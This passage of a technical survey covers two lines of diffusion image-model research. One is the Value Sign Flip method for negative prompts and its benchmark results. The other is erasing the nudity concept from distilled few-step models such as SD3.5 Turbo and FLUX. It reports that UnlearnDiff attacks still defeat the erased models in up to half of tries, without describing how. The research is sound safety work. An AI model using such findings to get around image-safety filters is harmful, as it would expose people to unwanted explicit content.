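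Value Sign Flip (VSF) does the cancelling inside the attention layers. It joins the keys of the main prompt (+) and the negative prompt (−), but reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

$$Z=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^+;K^-]^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)[V^+;\,-\alpha V^-]$$

Here $d$ is again the length of the vectors, and α sets the strength. Suppose the prompt is "bicycle", the negative prompt is "wheels" and α is 2. A location where a wheel is forming might give "wheels" a weight of 0.4, and it then receives 0.6 times the value for "bicycle" minus 0.8 times the value for "wheels". A patch of sky with a weight of 0.02 for "wheels" subtracts only 0.04 times that value. The amount subtracted thus varies with the location, layer and step. The keys keep their sign because they are used to locate the unwanted content. Reversing the whole text vector had almost no effect.

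In joint attention, the reversed values would also reach the text tokens and distort the prompt. To prevent this, VSF keeps two copies of the negative prompt. The normal copy passes through the network and picks up information from the image, while only the image tokens can attend to the reversed copy.

Guo and Du tested VSF on 200 deliberately hard prompt pairs, such as one asking for a bicycle without wheels, using two seeds per pair. A vision-language model judged the images. NASA and NAG are earlier methods that subtract attention outputs with a fixed strength.

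| Method | Main object present | Unwanted element absent | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 99.0% | 19.5% | 0.968 |
| NAG, tuned for removal | 97.5% | 32.0% | 0.901 |
| NASA | 97.0% | 38.0% | 0.867 |
| VSF, tuned for quality | 98.0% | 42.0% | 0.986 |
| VSF, tuned for removal | 87.0% | 54.5% | 0.952 |
| Ordinary guidance, 28 steps | 100% | 30.0% | 0.956 |

In a small manual check of 20 images per method, VSF tuned for quality removed the element in 55 percent of images, compared with 10 to 25 percent for the other methods. But people rated its image quality at 0.823, below the 0.895 for NAG's standard setting, whereas the automatic judge had scored VSF higher.

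These tests cover objects and their parts, not unsafe content or hostile prompts. Even the stronger setting left the unwanted element in 45 percent of images, so the evidence supports VSF more as an editing tool than as a safeguard.

### Erasing concepts from few-step models

Ziv and Sharif compared distilled student models with their teachers. FLUX.1-schnell's teacher is undisclosed, so they also distilled their own student from FLUX.1-dev using SCFM, a lighter distillation method. The table shows the share of images generated from the 1,000 explicit prompts that NudeNet flagged.

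| Method | SD3.5 Large (teacher) | SD3.5 Turbo (student) | FLUX.1-dev (teacher) | FLUX SCFM (student) | FLUX.1-schnell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% | 23.5% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% | 18.2% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% | 16.1% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% | 17.9% |
| DICE | – | 3.2% | – | 5.3% | 4.6% |

Every older method leaves more nudity in a student than in its teacher. Ziv and Sharif attribute this partly to the direction that ESD subtracts, which is the difference between the model's predictions for "nudity" and for an empty prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, this direction has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the teacher's and is 1.2 to 3.9 times as long. More heavily distilled students are also more sensitive to small changes in their weights.

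Neither explanation is complete. The SCFM student is hardly more sensitive than its teacher, yet it is harder to edit. Training the edit at a guidance setting of 1, which should help if the longer direction is the main problem, instead raised the flagged rate after EraseAnything from 8.2 to 13.8 percent on FLUX.1-dev and from 16.3 to 26.3 percent on the student.

The proposed remedy, DICE, keeps the ESD loss and EraseAnything's attention term but changes the training images and the preservation term. It trains on the student's finished pictures mixed with noise at random levels, because the images along the student's own short sampling path are mostly very noisy. The new preservation term penalizes departures from the student's original predictions. Training takes about five minutes on one H100 GPU.

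The edited students are still not safe against a determined user. UnlearnDiff attacks succeeded 26.5 to 50.0 percent of the time, and a second detector flagged 43 percent of the edited Turbo model's images. A developer who has the teacher can also train a LoRA edit on it and load that edit onto the student. With EraseAnything, this brought the student closer to the edited teacher's safety than editing the student directly did.

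### Does built-in guidance amplify unwanted content?

No published study seems to report the rate of unsafe images at several settings of a built-in guidance scale. In the closest measurement, Ziv and Sharif added noise to real photographs and measured the length of the "nudity" direction in a single prediction at different settings. On FLUX.1-dev, raising the setting from 1 to 3.5 increased the length from 17.8 to 64.1, a factor of 3.6. On the SCFM student, raising the setting to 5 increased the length from 18.6 to 90.2, a factor of 4.8.

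Explicit guidance would multiply the difference by exactly 3.5 and 5, since it has no effect on an empty prompt. The built-in setting therefore lengthens the "nudity" direction at a single step about as much as an explicit scale does. Amplification in finished images is likely but has not been measured, and its size can't be inferred from these factors. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, the NudeNet rate rose much more slowly above w = 4, although the explicit multiplier kept growing.

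Guidance may also account for some of the extra nudity in the SCFM student, because Ziv and Sharif ran the student at a guidance setting of 5 and its teacher at 3.5. Cutting FLUX.1-dev from 50 steps to 16 without changing the guidance setting also raised the flagged rate, from 25.6 to 28.1 percent, but that increase is less than half of the gap between teacher and student.

An operator of FLUX.1-dev can run the missing sweep by varying the guidance input while holding the prompts, seeds and number of steps fixed. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo has no such input, but its teacher uses an explicit guidance scale. Running the teacher at several scales would show how much guidance alone can change the teacher's unsafe rate, but not how much of that effect carried over to the student.
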